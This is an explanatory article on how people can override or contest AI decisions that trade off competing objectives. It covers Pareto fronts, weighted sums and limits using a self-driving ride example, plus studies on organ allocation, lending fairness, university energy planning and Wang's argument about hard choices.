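# Human override and contestability of AI decisions that trade off competing objectives

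## What overriding and contesting a trade-off mean

Many AI systems make decisions in which doing better on one goal means doing worse on another. A self-driving car that brakes late and corners fast gets its passenger there sooner but may make the passenger sick. An insurer that bases premiums on each customer's predicted diabetes risk brings its prices closer to its expected costs, but customers with the highest predicted risk pay more. People can intervene in two main ways. Someone with the necessary power can override the system, which means stopping or changing what it does. Someone who has to live with the decision can contest it, which means demanding, with reasons, that those responsible withdraw or change it.

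### What people asked for in the EUCA study

In *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) asked members of the public to imagine versions of both situations. EUCA, short for End-User-Centered explainable AI, is a toolkit for designers who have to explain an AI system's output to people without technical training. Conflicts between goals were a small part of the study. In 2019, the researchers recruited 32 adults aged 19 to 73, half of them women and none with a technical background in AI, through posters in libraries and community centres around Vancouver and notices on online community boards.

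The interviews were one-to-one, lasted 67 minutes on average, and used four invented tasks: estimating the price of one's house, checking one's risk of diabetes, deciding whether to buy a self-driving car, and studying for a biology exam with a bird-recognition tool. In each task, the interviewer used storyboards to show why someone might want an explanation, such as doubt about whether to trust the output or a wish to lower one's risk, and asked whether the participant wanted an explanation and, if so, of what. The participant then sorted cards that each showed one form of explanation, such as a bar chart of the factors behind a prediction, by picking and ranking the useful ones or sketching new ones.

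A conflict between goals was one of eleven such reasons and appeared in only two of the tasks. In the car task, participants had to imagine that they were prone to motion sickness and noticed it more often in autopilot mode. In the diabetes task, they had to imagine that an insurance company might use the prediction to set their premium and benefits.

Jin and colleagues found that when goals conflict, people want to be able to take over, or at least to give the system their input. One participant wanted the car to "allow me to stop, or asking to slow down if I'm feeling sick". They also found that people want an explanation of the conflict, which they may use to argue for or against one of the goals. Another participant, expecting higher payments or a refusal of cover, would try to find out what the prediction was based on, "maybe to discredit it".

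That second participant, number 16 in the transcripts, responded differently to other questions in the paper. When asked about trusting the same diabetes software, participant 16 was "less concerned about how it's getting there", so long as somebody could test its accuracy afterwards. When asked how to lower the risk, participant 16 read the chart of factors as advice and planned to eat differently rather than go to the gym every day. So the same person was content with an accuracy figure for this kind of prediction until money was at stake, and then wanted grounds to challenge the prediction.

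This is very little evidence, though. The passage on conflicting goals takes up a few sentences of a long paper, with one quoted participant for each situation and no count of how many others agreed. *Invisible Users* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2023) reported on the same 32 people and gave the subject one short paragraph. Of the 248 sets of card choices it analysed, 11 concerned a conflict between goals. In eight of those, the participant chose the card that showed which factors counted and how heavily. That fits the wish to find something to argue with, but 11 choices are too few to rank kinds of explanation.

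Nobody in the study was carsick or facing a higher premium, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the situations were fictional and the answers conjecture. Someone who imagines nausea during an interview might ask for less than someone who feels it on a motorway, or for something different. The researchers also introduce their findings by remarking that the human user, rather than the AI system, usually trades one goal against another. That is doubtful even in their own two scenarios, because the car's software or the insurer has already made the trade-off by the time the passenger feels ill or the customer sees the price.

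### The terms

An *objective* is something that a decision is meant to achieve or avoid, measured separately from other objectives. For a car choosing a route, travel time is one objective and the passenger's nausea is another. A *trade-off* is a choice in which doing better on one objective means doing worse on another. Not every complaint involves a trade-off. If the car could take a smoother road and arrive at the same time without doing worse on any other objective, somebody should simply fix the route.

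A *weight* is the amount of one objective that is treated as worth one unit of another. Suppose passengers rate their nausea from 0 to 10, and the car's designers treat a one-point reduction as worth three minutes of travel time. A gentler drive that reduces nausea by one point then counts as an improvement if it takes two minutes longer, but not if it takes five minutes longer. If the designers raise the weight to six minutes, it counts as an improvement in both cases, although nothing about the road, the car or the passenger has changed.

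Designers can also set a weight without noticing. If they never measure nausea, they have in effect given it a weight of zero. Jin and colleagues describe this kind of conflict, in which developers optimise a system for an incomplete objective while its users have several. Their example is a medical treatment that has to work and that the patient also has to be willing to keep up. They add that ethical and legal requirements may count as objectives too.

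The *operator* is the person who can change or stop the system's decision, and the *affected person* bears its consequences. A carsick passenger with a working "slow down" button is both. Without the button, the passenger is only an affected person and must rely on someone else to notice and intervene. In the insurance case, the operator is usually an underwriter, the employee who decides on what terms the insurer will accept a customer, and the affected person is the customer.

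The conflicts differ along with the roles. The passenger wants both to arrive soon and to feel well, and can settle the conflict by deciding whether arriving late or feeling ill would be worse today, at least as long as the choice doesn't endanger or delay anyone else. The insurer wants prices to follow expected costs, while the customer wants cover at a price she can afford, and neither can settle that conflict by consulting their own preferences.

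An *override* is an operator's act of stopping, changing or replacing a system's decision. The participant who wanted to stop or slow the car was asking for two rather different overrides. Stopping ends the ride, so the passenger loses the chance of arriving on time. Slowing down leaves the car in charge of the driving and makes the ride more comfortable but longer, which is much closer to adjusting the weight the car gives to comfort.

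To *contest* a decision is to demand, with reasons, that those responsible revoke or change it after it has been made. An operator can override a decision without explaining why to anyone, but an affected person who lacks that power must persuade someone who has it.

The two scenarios also differ in timing. A passenger can feel the effect of a decision and act on it during the ride. An insurance customer usually learns of the decision from the quote or renewal letter, after the insurer has run the prediction and set the price. Participants in the study knew in advance that the insurer might use the prediction, so one of them could plan a defence, but a real customer may have no such warning. The insurer can at least cancel an increase and refund the money. A complaint after the ride can't undo an hour of nausea, so even a successful one helps the passenger less than a way to slow the car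 during the ride.

### Contest, recourse and justification

A customer unhappy about her premium might want any of several things, and an insurer that mistakes one for another will answer the wrong question. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes three. *Contesting* is an attempt to change a past decision. *Recourse* is what an affected person can do to get a better decision in future. *Justification* concerns whether anyone should be using the system in the first place, for all the people it may affect. The paper's examples come from hiring, medicine and mortgages, but the distinction applies fairly easily to insurance.

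Suppose, then, that an insurer raises a woman's premium because its software puts her at high risk of diabetes.

She contests the decision if she discovers that the software used another patient's blood sugar reading and demands that the insurer rerun the calculation. Huang and Grote count a rerun, a review or a correction as forms of revocation, so she need not ask for the old premium back immediately. She also need not prove that the right premium is lower. They distinguish evidence that is enough to trigger a review from evidence that is enough to overturn the decision, and they require only the former. She must therefore show a serious possibility of error, and the wrong reading is enough to show that.

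Huang and Grote define contestability as providing information that the affected person can use "as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked". By this definition, an insurer could run a well-staffed complaints line and its premiums would still not be contestable if customers could not find out anything that might serve as grounds for a complaint.

She seeks recourse if she accepts this year's premium and asks what would lower the next one. The insurer might tell her that a blood sugar level below a stated threshold would put her in a cheaper band at renewal. The two sides are supposed to cooperate, and she assumes that the decision was sound and that the advice reflects how the model works. The advice also has to concern something she can change, so it doesn't help her to hear that a younger customer would pay less. Even advice she can follow may disappoint her, because a model can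 pick up on a habit that is correlated with diabetes but doesn't cause it. Several participants in the EUCA study missed this and read a chart of important factors as a list of things to fix.

The customer asks for justification if she wants to know why the insurer prices by predicted diabetes at all. In a contest, she has to find the error, possibly against an insurer with little interest in her finding it. When the use of the whole system is at issue, Huang and Grote put the burden of proof on the developers and the institution that relies on the model, who would have to show that its predictions are reliable and that there are legitimate grounds for using them. Where relevant, this includes showing that the model performs similarly for different groups. Experts have to do most of this work, since an ordinary customer can't be expected to audit a model, but she is entitled to an assurance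 that somebody competent has done it.

The answers can differ. The insurer might have an excellent case for its model but the wrong blood test in her file, or it might have every figure right and still be following an indefensible practice.

It isn't always clear whether a complaint about a trade-off contests a decision or demands a justification. Huang and Grote examine contests based on discrimination, on a general pattern that doesn't hold for the particular person, and on errors such as outdated data. Our customer may have none of these grounds. Her data may be correct and the prediction sound, but she may object that the insurer gives too much weight to matching price to risk and too little to keeping cover affordable for people who are likely to fall ill. If the same weight applies to every customer, she seems to be demanding a justification, even though she complains about her own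 bill. If the insurer's rules allow an exception for hardship and the underwriter overlooked it, she has an ordinary contest. Whoever receives the complaint has to work out which it is, and the customer may not know either.

Huang and Grote assume that the machine makes the whole decision, though they grant that this is unrealistic in many fields. The assumption fails once an underwriter can override the model. The customer then needs to know both how good the prediction was and what the underwriter did with it, because a person can misuse a sound prediction or make up for a bad one. So an insurer that gives its staff more power to override may make its decisions harder for customers to contest, unless the staff record what they changed and why. Some writers include the possibility of human intervention in the definition of contestability, as Huang and Grote note of Alfrink and colleagues.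 For trade-offs, it seems better to keep override and contestability separate, because the person who can override a decision and the person who needs to contest it are often on opposite sides.

### The order of the work

Setting this up for a real system involves six tasks, which are easiest to do in this order. The first is to make the trade-off visible, because people can't sensibly settle a conflict without knowing the options and what each would sacrifice. The second is for someone with the authority to settle the trade-off by choosing a weight or some other rule. No rule will suit every case, so the third is to choose which decisions go to a person. The fourth is to build the override, which may have to work within seconds for a passenger and within days for an underwriter. The fifth is to provide explanations, once there is a definite rule, and perhaps a definite human choice, to explain.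 The last is to handle challenges. A good challenge may well show that someone settled the trade-off badly, and then some of the earlier work has to be redone.

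## Making the trade-off visible

Making a trade-off visible is fairly routine. Whoever runs the system lists the objectives and who is affected by each, then measures every option on each objective separately. They discard any option that is worse than another on at least one objective and better on none, and show the rest to the people who have to choose. Weighting the objectives comes last because, although starting with weights is quicker, nobody would then know what they were giving up.

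### Listing, measuring and discarding

The list has to include who is affected by each objective, because an average can hide some people's losses. *A discrete time simulation model for kidney allocation in Germany* tested the effect of dropping a special allocation programme for older patients. In the simulation, waiting times became less unequal for younger adults and overall survival after transplants improved slightly, but older patients found it harder to get a kidney. Tracking only overall survival would have shown the small improvement and missed the older patients' reduced access.

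What counts as an option also matters. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes how a self-driving car's planning software selects a path at every time step, which is too often for a person to look at alternatives. People can instead compare whole driving styles and leave the software to follow the one they choose.

In a hypothetical example, a car can make the same trip in five driving styles, and its designers have measured how long each takes and what share of passengers feel sick.

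| Style | Journey time | Chance of sickness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 min | 30% |
| B | 23 min | 18% |
| C | 27 min | 12% |
| D | 28 min | 20% |
| E | 22 min | 23% |

One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. C dominates D because it is a minute faster and makes fewer people sick. B dominates D too. So if time and nausea are the only things that matter, the designers can drop D without knowing how passengers weigh one against the other.

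None of the other four options is dominated, and together they make up the *Pareto front*. Moving along it improves one objective and worsens the other. Going from A to E adds two minutes and reduces risk by seven percentage points. Going from E to B adds one more minute and reduces risk by five points, and going from B to C adds four minutes and reduces it by six. A passenger can form an opinion from these figures without knowing what a weight is.

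Real figures would have some error. If the designers had tried each style on 100 passengers, the standard error of E's 23% would be about four percentage points, so they couldn't be sure that E was riskier than B. The chart should show that uncertainty, or people will worry about differences that may not exist.

Charts also get harder to read as objectives multiply. *A Technique Based on Trade-off Maps to Visualise and Analyse Relationships* (Lankaites Pinheiro, Landa-Silva and Atkin, 2025) gives an example with 19 options on a front and three objectives. No option scores above 50 on all three, but this doesn't show up in charts of two objectives at a time or in the correlations between them. It is obvious in a table with the high scores in green and the low ones in red. In another example, two objectives look unrelated overall but conflict in one half of the range and improve together in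 the other, so a low correlation doesn't prove that people can have both.

### What a weight does to the choice

The usual way to get a single answer from several objectives is to multiply each objective by its weight, add the results into a *weighted sum*, and take the option with the best total. In the ride example, a style's total is its minutes plus *w* times its percentage points of sickness risk, and the lowest total is best. The weight *w* is then the number of extra minutes worth accepting to reduce the risk by one percentage point.

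A's total is 20 + 30*w* and B's is 23 + 18*w*. These are equal when 12*w* = 3, or *w* = 0.25. The same calculation for B and C gives 6*w* = 4, or *w* of about 0.67. A therefore has the lowest total when *w* is below 0.25, B when it is between 0.25 and about 0.67, and C when it is higher.

This is a good reason to look at the options before discussing weights. Two people could disagree over whether *w* should be 0.3 or 0.6, but the car would drive in style B either way. Raising *w* from 0.24 to 0.26, however, switches the car from style A to style B and cuts the chance of sickness from 30% to 18%.

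A is better than E whenever *w* is below about 0.29, and B is better than E whenever *w* is above 0.2. These ranges overlap, so E is not the best option at any weight. But E is still on the Pareto front, and somebody might reasonably want it.

This happens because the move from A to E removes 3.5 points of risk per extra minute, while the move from E to B removes five. Anyone willing to spend an extra minute to remove 3.5 points would also spend one to remove five, and so would go straight on to B. A weighted sum selects a middle option only if each further minute removes less risk than the one before.

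The same thing is visible on a chart with minutes along the bottom and chance of sickness up the side, where better options lie towards the bottom left. A string pulled tight around that side of the points would touch A, B and C, and E would lie just behind it, in a dent between A and B. A shape is *convex* if a straight line between any two of its points never leaves the shape, so a convex shape has no dents. All options with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and changing the weight only tilts that line. A line moving in from the bottom left always touches the string before it reaches a point in a dent, whatever its tilt, so no weight can select that point. If E's chance of sickness were 21% instead of 23%, E would be in front of the string between A and B, and weights from about 0.22 to 0.33 would select it.

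A taxi company that makes thousands of trips doesn't need E. It could use style A for a third of its rides and B for the rest, and its average would be 22 minutes and 22% sickness, which is better than E. But a passenger making a single trip can't average the two styles. If her train leaves in 22 minutes, B makes her miss it and A carries a higher risk of sickness than she needs to accept, so E is the best style for her. A comfort slider that adjusts *w* would never offer her E, wherever she set it. Someone has to offer her E directly or use a different kind of rule for choosing on the front.

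### Hundreds of policies for livers

*Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, by Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues, applies this approach to how far a donated liver should travel in the United States. Allowing longer journeys lets more livers reach the sickest patients and makes a patient's chances depend less on where she lives. But longer journeys cost more and may damage the organ.

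The researchers used records of patients and donated livers from 2010 and 2011 and simulated each policy 20 times. The policies belonged to seven schemes. One drew districts on the map, four drew circles around the donor's hospital, and two ranked most patients across the country by a score equal to medical urgency minus λ times distance, where λ is a weight that the policymaker sets. (The most urgent patients within 600 nautical miles came first in any case.)

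In a hypothetical example, one patient has an urgency score of 33 and is 500 miles from the donor, and another has a score of 28 and is 50 miles away. If λ is 0.01 per mile, their totals are 28 and 27.5, and the distant patient gets the first offer. Raising λ to 0.02 changes the totals to 23 and 27, so the nearer patient gets it instead.

In the ride, the passenger's *w* applied directly to the outcomes she cares about, whereas λ only ranks patients for one liver, so nobody can tell from it how many people will die in a year. To find that out, Bertsimas and colleagues had to simulate the whole system. They recorded the results separately for each policy: deaths on the waiting list and after transplant, the distance and time that livers travelled, the share that went by air, and how much patients' urgency at transplant varied between places.

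Wang reports that the team simulated hundreds of configurations, plotted which ones were dominated by others, and left the choice among the rest to the policy community. That division of labour seems right, because a simulation can estimate how many deaths go with a given degree of equality between regions but can't determine how many would be acceptable.

The front is only as accurate as the simulation behind it. If surgeons respond to new rules by accepting or refusing different livers, old records may be a poor guide. A similar project on lungs shows how far estimates can differ. In *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*, Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues projected that the weighted score they helped design, which has governed lung allocation in the United States since 9 March 2023, would reduce deaths on the waiting list by about 20%, or 62 a year. Independent simulations by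 the national transplant registry put the reduction at 40%, or 87 a year. Both estimates favour the new policy, but the trade-off between lives saved and longer flights would look quite different depending on which one was used.

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes these rules, has also tried asking people about weights directly. OPTN's *Update on Continuous Distribution of Livers and Intestines* invited the public to join an exercise to help rank the attributes that would go into a liver score. This is a sensible way to learn what people value in general, but as Papalexopoulos and colleagues point out, even experts with a simulator find it hard to anticipate what outcomes a set of weights will produce. OPTN's committees had typically worked by trial and error, simulating a few policies, discussing the results and trying again. Developing the kidney rules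 took a decade and well over 30 simulated options.

Faster computing makes it practical to show people outcomes first. *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* reports a method that cut the time needed to simulate a year of kidney allocation from more than six hours to about 15 seconds. The team could then simulate thousands of policies and give committee members a website to explore them. People can also state the outcomes they want and have a computer search for weights that would produce them. *Designing Continuous Distribution for Liver Allocation* did this for livers, aiming to reduce deaths without exceeding the current travel burden.

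None of this has yet led to a new score for livers. The liver committee was about to start using such optimisation in its decisions, according to a concept paper (OPTN, 2024). In July 2025, its chair told members that the responsible federal agency had directed them to pause the work. OPTN (2025) recorded that the work had not been cancelled. In January 2026, the network's executive committee allowed work to begin on a project called "Optimizing Liver Allocation", but the vote changed no policy (OPTN, 2026).

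### How trade-offs get hidden

The liver researchers set out to show a trade-off. Usually nobody does this, so anyone judging a system has to work out whether someone has already made a trade-off.

Often an engineer has made the trade-off while trying to get the system to work properly. In standard practice, as Wang describes it, a car's planner adds up weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress, staying in lane and energy use, and engineers set the weights by running test scenarios. Wang calls this "pragmatic, not normative", meaning that nobody claims the weights are a defensible ethical judgement about how to distribute risk. Engineers have good reason to tune the weights this way, since a car that wobbles between lanes is unusable. But the weights also determine how much comfort the finished car gives up for each minute it saves, and no one decided that this was the right amount.

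A reviewer can detect this by asking the engineers to restate a weight as an exchange rate, such as minutes of journey time per percentage point of sickness. If they can only answer that the car passed its tests at that value, nobody has considered the trade-off. The engineers can fix this by rerunning the tests over a wide range of weights and recording journey time and sickness for each. Engineers already study how changing the weights affects a planner's behaviour, but mainly to find values that work reliably in different driving conditions.

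Units can hide a trade-off even from people who thought about the weights. Suppose the designers of the five-style car choose *w* = 0.5, which selects B. A colleague then rewrites the software to store the chance of sickness as a fraction, so 30% becomes 0.30, but leaves the weight in the settings file at 0.5. Sickness now counts for a hundredth of what it did, and the car switches to A.

Rescaling is harder to spot. Software often converts each objective to a scale on which the best available option scores 0 and the worst scores 1. With equal weights on those scales, B wins among the five styles. Adding a very gentle style that takes 40 minutes and makes 11% of passengers sick stretches the time scale, so each minute counts for less. C then overtakes B, even though the weights haven't changed and the new style is far from winning.

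The organ scores are vulnerable to the same problem. The lung score combines expected survival with and without a transplant, a function of distance, and points for patients who are hard to match. Papalexopoulos and colleagues say that suitable weights are hard to identify because these quantities and their units differ. A weight of 10% on distance means little until someone specifies how many miles earn how many points. A reviewer can test the weights by changing the units and converting the weights to match, and then by adding or removing an option that nobody would pick. If the decision changes in either test, the weights don't mean what people think they mean.

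A chart can't show an objective that nobody measured. If the designers had recorded only journey time, A would have dominated the other four styles and there would have seemed to be no trade-off.

Such omissions tend to show in what people do. Suppose passengers keep choosing D, which is slower than B and makes more people sick. They may be confused, but D may also be the only style that avoids a frightening junction. If so, D was never dominated, and the designers discarded it because their list left out an objective. When people repeatedly override a system in favour of an option that looks worse on every measure, it is worth asking them why before correcting them. However, the people affected by the missing objective may be unable to override the system, and their complaints may then be the only sign of the omission.

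Designers may also measure a stand-in instead of the outcome that matters. For example, an insurer might judge a diabetes model by its accuracy and never check who ends up without cover. Its charts could then all be correct and still omit an objective that customers care about. Designers can test for this by taking options that score equally well on the stand-in and measuring how each affects the people involved.

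### Measuring benefits instead of predictions

Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026), in *First-See-Then-Design*, ran this kind of check on decisions about loans, hiring and medical care. Designers of lending software commonly measure its performance by accuracy and its fairness by *equality of opportunity*, which requires that applicants who would repay get loans at the same rate in every group. Both measures compare the decisions with who would repay, but leave out how much a loan helps an applicant or a refusal hurts them.

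The researchers replaced the measures of both performance and fairness. They measured performance by the lender's expected profit. For applicants, they assigned a benefit or harm to each combination of decision and outcome, such as getting a loan and repaying it, and judged fairness by comparing the average benefit in different groups. An egalitarian measure adds up the gaps between groups, while a Rawlsian one, named after the philosopher John Rawls, considers only how well the worst-off group does. The researchers trained a model to estimate each person's outcome, kept it fixed, and varied only the rule that turned the estimate into a decision. This gave them a front of trade-offs between the lender's benefit and fairness to applicants, which they want the parties to see before anyone picks a rule.

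On a well-known set of German credit records, the rules that were best for accuracy and equality of opportunity covered only a small region of the new chart, and other rules often did better there. How much the lender lost by being fair also depended heavily on the definition of fairness. With a separate threshold for each group, the lender could keep about 98% of its maximum benefit under the Rawlsian measure. Closing the egalitarian gap entirely left it with less than 75%. A regulator might well think that loss worthwhile, but one who demanded a zero gap without seeing the chart wouldn't know about it.

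Gupta and colleagues also tried randomised rules, which give an applicant near the threshold a certain probability of getting the loan, much as the taxi company could mix A and B. They prove, under some assumptions about how benefits add up, that randomising extends the front only where the front without it curves the wrong way, such as at a dent.

The gain from randomising varied widely in their experiments. They scored each set of rules from 0 to 1 by how much of the chart it opened up. Under the egalitarian measure, with the same rule for every group, randomising raised the score from 0.01 to 0.30 on one set of loan applications held back for testing, but left it at 0.16 on records of sepsis patients. On the German records, the score rose from 0.18 to 0.35 with the data used to choose the rules but only from 0.29 to 0.31 with new data, which suggests that a front drawn from past cases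 can overstate what the rules will achieve in new ones.

A lottery improves the lender's average, but each applicant gets only one draw, and a refused applicant may not care that the system is fairer overall. Gupta and colleagues accept that randomising must be justified and clearly communicated. They also raise legal and ethical concerns about using separate thresholds for different groups, although this gave the best results.

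Another difficulty is that someone has to put numbers on the benefits. The researchers chose values to suit each setting and say they aren't recommendations. They argue, plausibly, that the general pattern depends on the structure of the parties' interests and not on the exact values, but a figure such as 75% could easily change with different values. A bank using the method would have to decide how bad it is for a creditworthy applicant to be turned down. That number is itself a weight, and the bank has an interest in keeping it low.

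## Deciding who settles the conflict, and by what rule

Once people can see what they would give up under each option, someone with the authority to do so has to choose a rule for picking one. Who has that authority is a separate question from which rule to use. A passenger who is entitled to decide how her car drives may prefer a fixed rule so that she doesn't have to think about it, and a regulator who is entitled to decide may leave the choice to passengers.

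### Four rules on the same ride

*Fixed weights* are the usual rule. If the designers of the five-style car treat one percentage point of sickness as worth half a minute, the car always drives in style B, which takes 23 minutes and makes 18% of passengers sick. A fixed weight gives an answer on every trip, including trips nobody foresaw. Testers can predict the result, and critics can challenge a specific number. But the same number applies to a passenger who gets carsick easily and to one who has never felt sick. A big enough gain on one objective can also make up for any loss on the other. At half a minute per point, a style that arrived in five minutes and made half its passengers sick would beat B. No weight would select E, because E lies in a dent in the front.

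A *limit* can select style E. The designers might rule out any style that makes more than 25% of passengers sick and choose the fastest of the rest, which is E, at 22 minutes and 23% sick. The limit could also be on time. A passenger whose train leaves in 22 minutes would get E if she asked for the least sickening style that gets her there in time.

Limits are easy to announce and check, but differences that don't cross the limit have no effect on the choice. If the engineers found a style that took 22 and a half minutes and made only 5% of passengers sick, the car would still choose E to save 30 seconds. Sometimes no option meets the limit. None of the five styles gets sickness below 10%, so designers who set the limit there would need a fallback. Setting a limit also involves a trade-off, even if nobody describes it as one. Raising the limit from 25% to 30% would allow style A again, which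 saves two minutes and makes seven more passengers in every hundred sick.

*Strict priority* ranks the objectives and uses the lower one only to break ties. The car picks C if comfort comes first and A if time does. This suits people who think one objective should never be traded for the other, and nobody has to set an exchange rate between them. But exact ties are rare when designers measure outcomes finely, so the lower objective rarely affects the choice. Suppose the designers add a very gentle style that takes 40 minutes and makes 11% of passengers sick. A comfort-first car would switch from C to this style, adding 13 minutes to the trip to reduce the risk of sickness by one percentage point.

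The designers can also have the car *ask the passenger*. She knows whether she has a train to catch or has just eaten a large lunch, and none of the other rules can use that information. But she may be asleep, or a child, or inclined to accept whatever the screen suggests. Wang also points out that a car that handed every hard choice to its driver would defeat the purpose of self-driving and could be seriously dangerous. So the car should ask about driving style before it sets off and let her change her answer later. Somebody still has to use one of the other rules to decide which styles to offer and what the car does if she doesn't answer.

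### When the user should decide

When a passenger is alone in the car, the user should settle the conflict between her own time and her own nausea. Both the delay and the nausea would affect only her, and she knows how much she minds each. If she chooses style A to catch a flight and regrets it, nobody else has grounds for complaint.

The answer fails when the harm falls on someone else. Suppose style A takes corners so fast that it also raises the risk of hitting a cyclist. The passenger would save a few minutes by endangering a cyclist who never agreed to the risk and can't override the choice. Someone who answers to cyclists as well as passengers, such as a regulator, should make choices like this, probably by setting a limit. The regulator would cap the risk to people outside the car, and the passenger would choose among the styles that stay under the cap.

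A passenger's comfort can't always be separated from the risk to others. Hard braking makes the passenger sick and may also cause the driver behind to hit her car. A very slow style may be pleasant for her but tempt other drivers to overtake recklessly. So designers have to measure how each style affects people outside the car before they offer it as a comfort setting.

"The user" is also ambiguous. In insurance it would be the underwriter, so letting the user decide would mean letting the insurer decide, and the insurer is a party to the conflict. For that reason, the insurer shouldn't be the only one to set the rule the underwriter applies, though the underwriter can still make individual decisions, since somebody has to.

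The organisation that buys a system often settles part of the conflict before any underwriter or doctor uses it. In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, Hunsicker, König and Langer asked 468 people, most of them in the United Kingdom, to imagine that they were the buyer and choose one of three systems. The first was right 75% of the time and fully transparent, the second 85% and partly transparent, and the third 95% and not transparent at all. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one use for the system: predicting an eye disease, screening job applicants, scoring applicants for credit, or selecting offenders for a rehabilitation programme.

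Participants favoured accuracy more in medicine than elsewhere. The odds of choosing a more accurate system were 1.88 times as high in medicine as in hiring or credit scoring, and 1.67 times as high as in criminal justice. The differences in probability are smaller than these odds ratios may suggest. If half of participants would choose the more accurate of two systems for hiring, an odds ratio of 1.88 means that about 65% would do so for medicine.

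Half of the participants read about error rates instead of accuracy rates. This made no significant difference to their choices, but participants who read about accuracy trusted their chosen system more. Participants who read that they would have to justify their choice seemed to lean towards accuracy, but Hunsicker and colleagues declined to interpret this effect because it depended on which inattentive participants they excluded.

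The experimental conditions together explained only about 4% of the variation in choices. Personality had some influence, with people who tend to trust machines preferring accuracy and people who enjoy exploring technology preferring transparency. The participants were members of the public, not real buyers, so the percentages may not apply to hospitals or banks. But real buyers, like the participants, choose on behalf of other people. An employer who buys the opaque system makes it harder for rejected applicants to find grounds for a challenge, and may not notice.

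### When the people affected disagree

Sometimes everyone affected by a decision has a fair claim to make it, but they want different things. Two passengers sharing a car can probably reach an agreement. *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (Bergup, Finke and colleagues, 2026) examines a much larger case, the future energy supply of Ruhr University Bochum in Germany. The university used about 209 gigawatt-hours in 2019 and has to stop its greenhouse gas emissions by 2045.

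The researchers first interviewed 16 people, including managers, students, staff, utility providers and a member of a climate initiative, about what the new supply should achieve. The interviews produced 11 measures, such as running costs, investment costs, land use, exposure to energy prices and the number of lorries crossing the campus. A computer model then found 691 options, made up of the cheapest workable system and different systems that cost at most 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% more. This is the limit rule again, since the model caps cost and looks for variety within the cap.

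In a second round, the researchers asked stakeholders how much each measure mattered to them and used each stakeholder's answers to rank every option. Two people answered jointly, which left 11 sets of preferences. Most stakeholders gave economic performance more weight than any other broad goal, yet the cheapest option ranked between 50th and 200th and made the top 10% for only three of them. Bergup and colleagues conclude that stakeholders seem to accept higher costs in return for improvements elsewhere.

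That is plausible, but they inferred it from the rankings. No stakeholder had to approve a more expensive system or pay for it. A rank also depends on what else is on the list, and 50th sounds worse than it is when the model has produced many similar variants. The utility providers took part only in the first round, so the rankings don't include their preferences.

No option was in every stakeholder's top 10%, and people with similar rankings often came from different institutional groups, so one student representative can't be assumed to speak for students. Stakeholders agreed more on parts of the system. In every stakeholder's favourite options, a deep geothermal plant and waste heat from the university's data centre were both used at full capacity. Most of the disagreement was about whether to meet the remaining heat demand with electricity or biomass. Whoever has the authority to decide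 can therefore go ahead with the agreed parts and use the meetings to discuss the rest. Bergup and colleagues suggest a joint workshop for this.

The study also provides evidence against weighted sums. The researchers showed stakeholders hypothetical options to find out whether a very good score on one objective could make up for a very bad score on another. Most rejected this, so the researchers replaced the sum with a formula that penalises options with uneven scores. It raises each score *v*, between 0 and 1, to a power γ, averages the results using the weights, and raises the average to the power 1/γ. With γ = 1, this is an ordinary weighted sum. The researchers used γ = 0.2. An option that scores 0.9 and 0.1 on two equally weighted objectives gets about 0.34, while one that scores 0.5 on both gets 0.5. A weighted sum would give both options 0.5.

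### When there is no right weight

One stakeholder in Bochum declined to weight the environmental objectives at all, and said that long experience in the field made it difficult to state a general preference using the chosen measures. That may only have been a complaint about the measures. But a person can also be unable to rank two options when the measures are fine and nobody else is involved. Wang argues that AI systems can't recognise this situation. The argument, which first appeared in 2025 and which Wang revised for a conference in 2026, has five premises:

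1. Some choices are *hard*, in the sense that neither option is better and the two aren't equal either.
2. A choice can remain hard when the chooser knows exactly what would follow from each option.
3. AI agents choose by optimising, which means either giving each option a single score or listing the options that no other option dominates.
4. Single scores can't represent a hard choice.
5. A list of undominated options can't single out the hard choices.

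It follows that an agent built as an optimiser can't identify hard choices.

Wang supports the first premise with a case from the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre. A student must either join the Free French forces to fight the Nazis or stay at home with his elderly mother, and he finds neither option better. To show that the options aren't equal, philosophers use the *small-improvement test*. If they were exactly equal, a slight improvement to one would make it better. But if the student learned that he could contribute slightly more to the fight, he still wouldn't know which to choose.

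The test also works on the ride. Suppose a passenger has no preference between B (23 minutes, 18%) and C (27 minutes, 12%), and the designers then make C a minute faster. If she still has no preference, she did not regard the original B and C as equal.

The second premise is that better forecasts wouldn't help. The student could know exactly what he would achieve as a soldier and how much his mother would suffer, and still not know how to weigh one against the other.

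The fourth premise holds because, of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, so two scores can't stand in the relation that makes a choice hard. The fifth holds because a list of undominated options contains easy choices as well as hard ones. Wang gives the example of choosing between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Neither option dominates the other, because only the second provides cake, but nobody would find the choice hard. The list also can't separate hard choices from indifference. A shopper might regard three apples and four oranges as exactly as good as one apple and seven oranges, or might be unable to compare them, and both bundles would be on the list either way.

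Wang derives several problems for *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. Many alignment methods require an exact set of weights, so they fail if no exact set is correct. This would be true even if every ethicist agreed about which values matter and why, because they could also agree that a range of weights is acceptable. Pure utilitarianism and a strict ranking of principles both avoid this problem. Another problem is that people may not trust a machine that never finds a choice hard, just as they would think something was wrong with Sartre's student if he had found his choice easy.

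The last problem is that people's choices don't always reveal their preferences. Somebody who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may prefer Lisbon, may have picked at random because she couldn't compare them, or may have thought about it until she formed a preference. The booking looks the same in all three cases, so a system that learns from bookings can't infer what she values.

The most direct objection is that one option really is better, or the two really are equal, and the choice is hard only because the student doesn't know which. Philosophers call this view *epistemicism*. Wang disagrees with it and calls it a minority position, but doesn't argue against it. The view is stronger than this treatment suggests, because it can explain the small-improvement test. If the passenger thinks C could be better or worse than B by as much as five minutes, a one-minute improvement won't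 remove her doubt. Perfect forecasts don't settle the matter either, because the student might know what will happen and still not know how much it matters.

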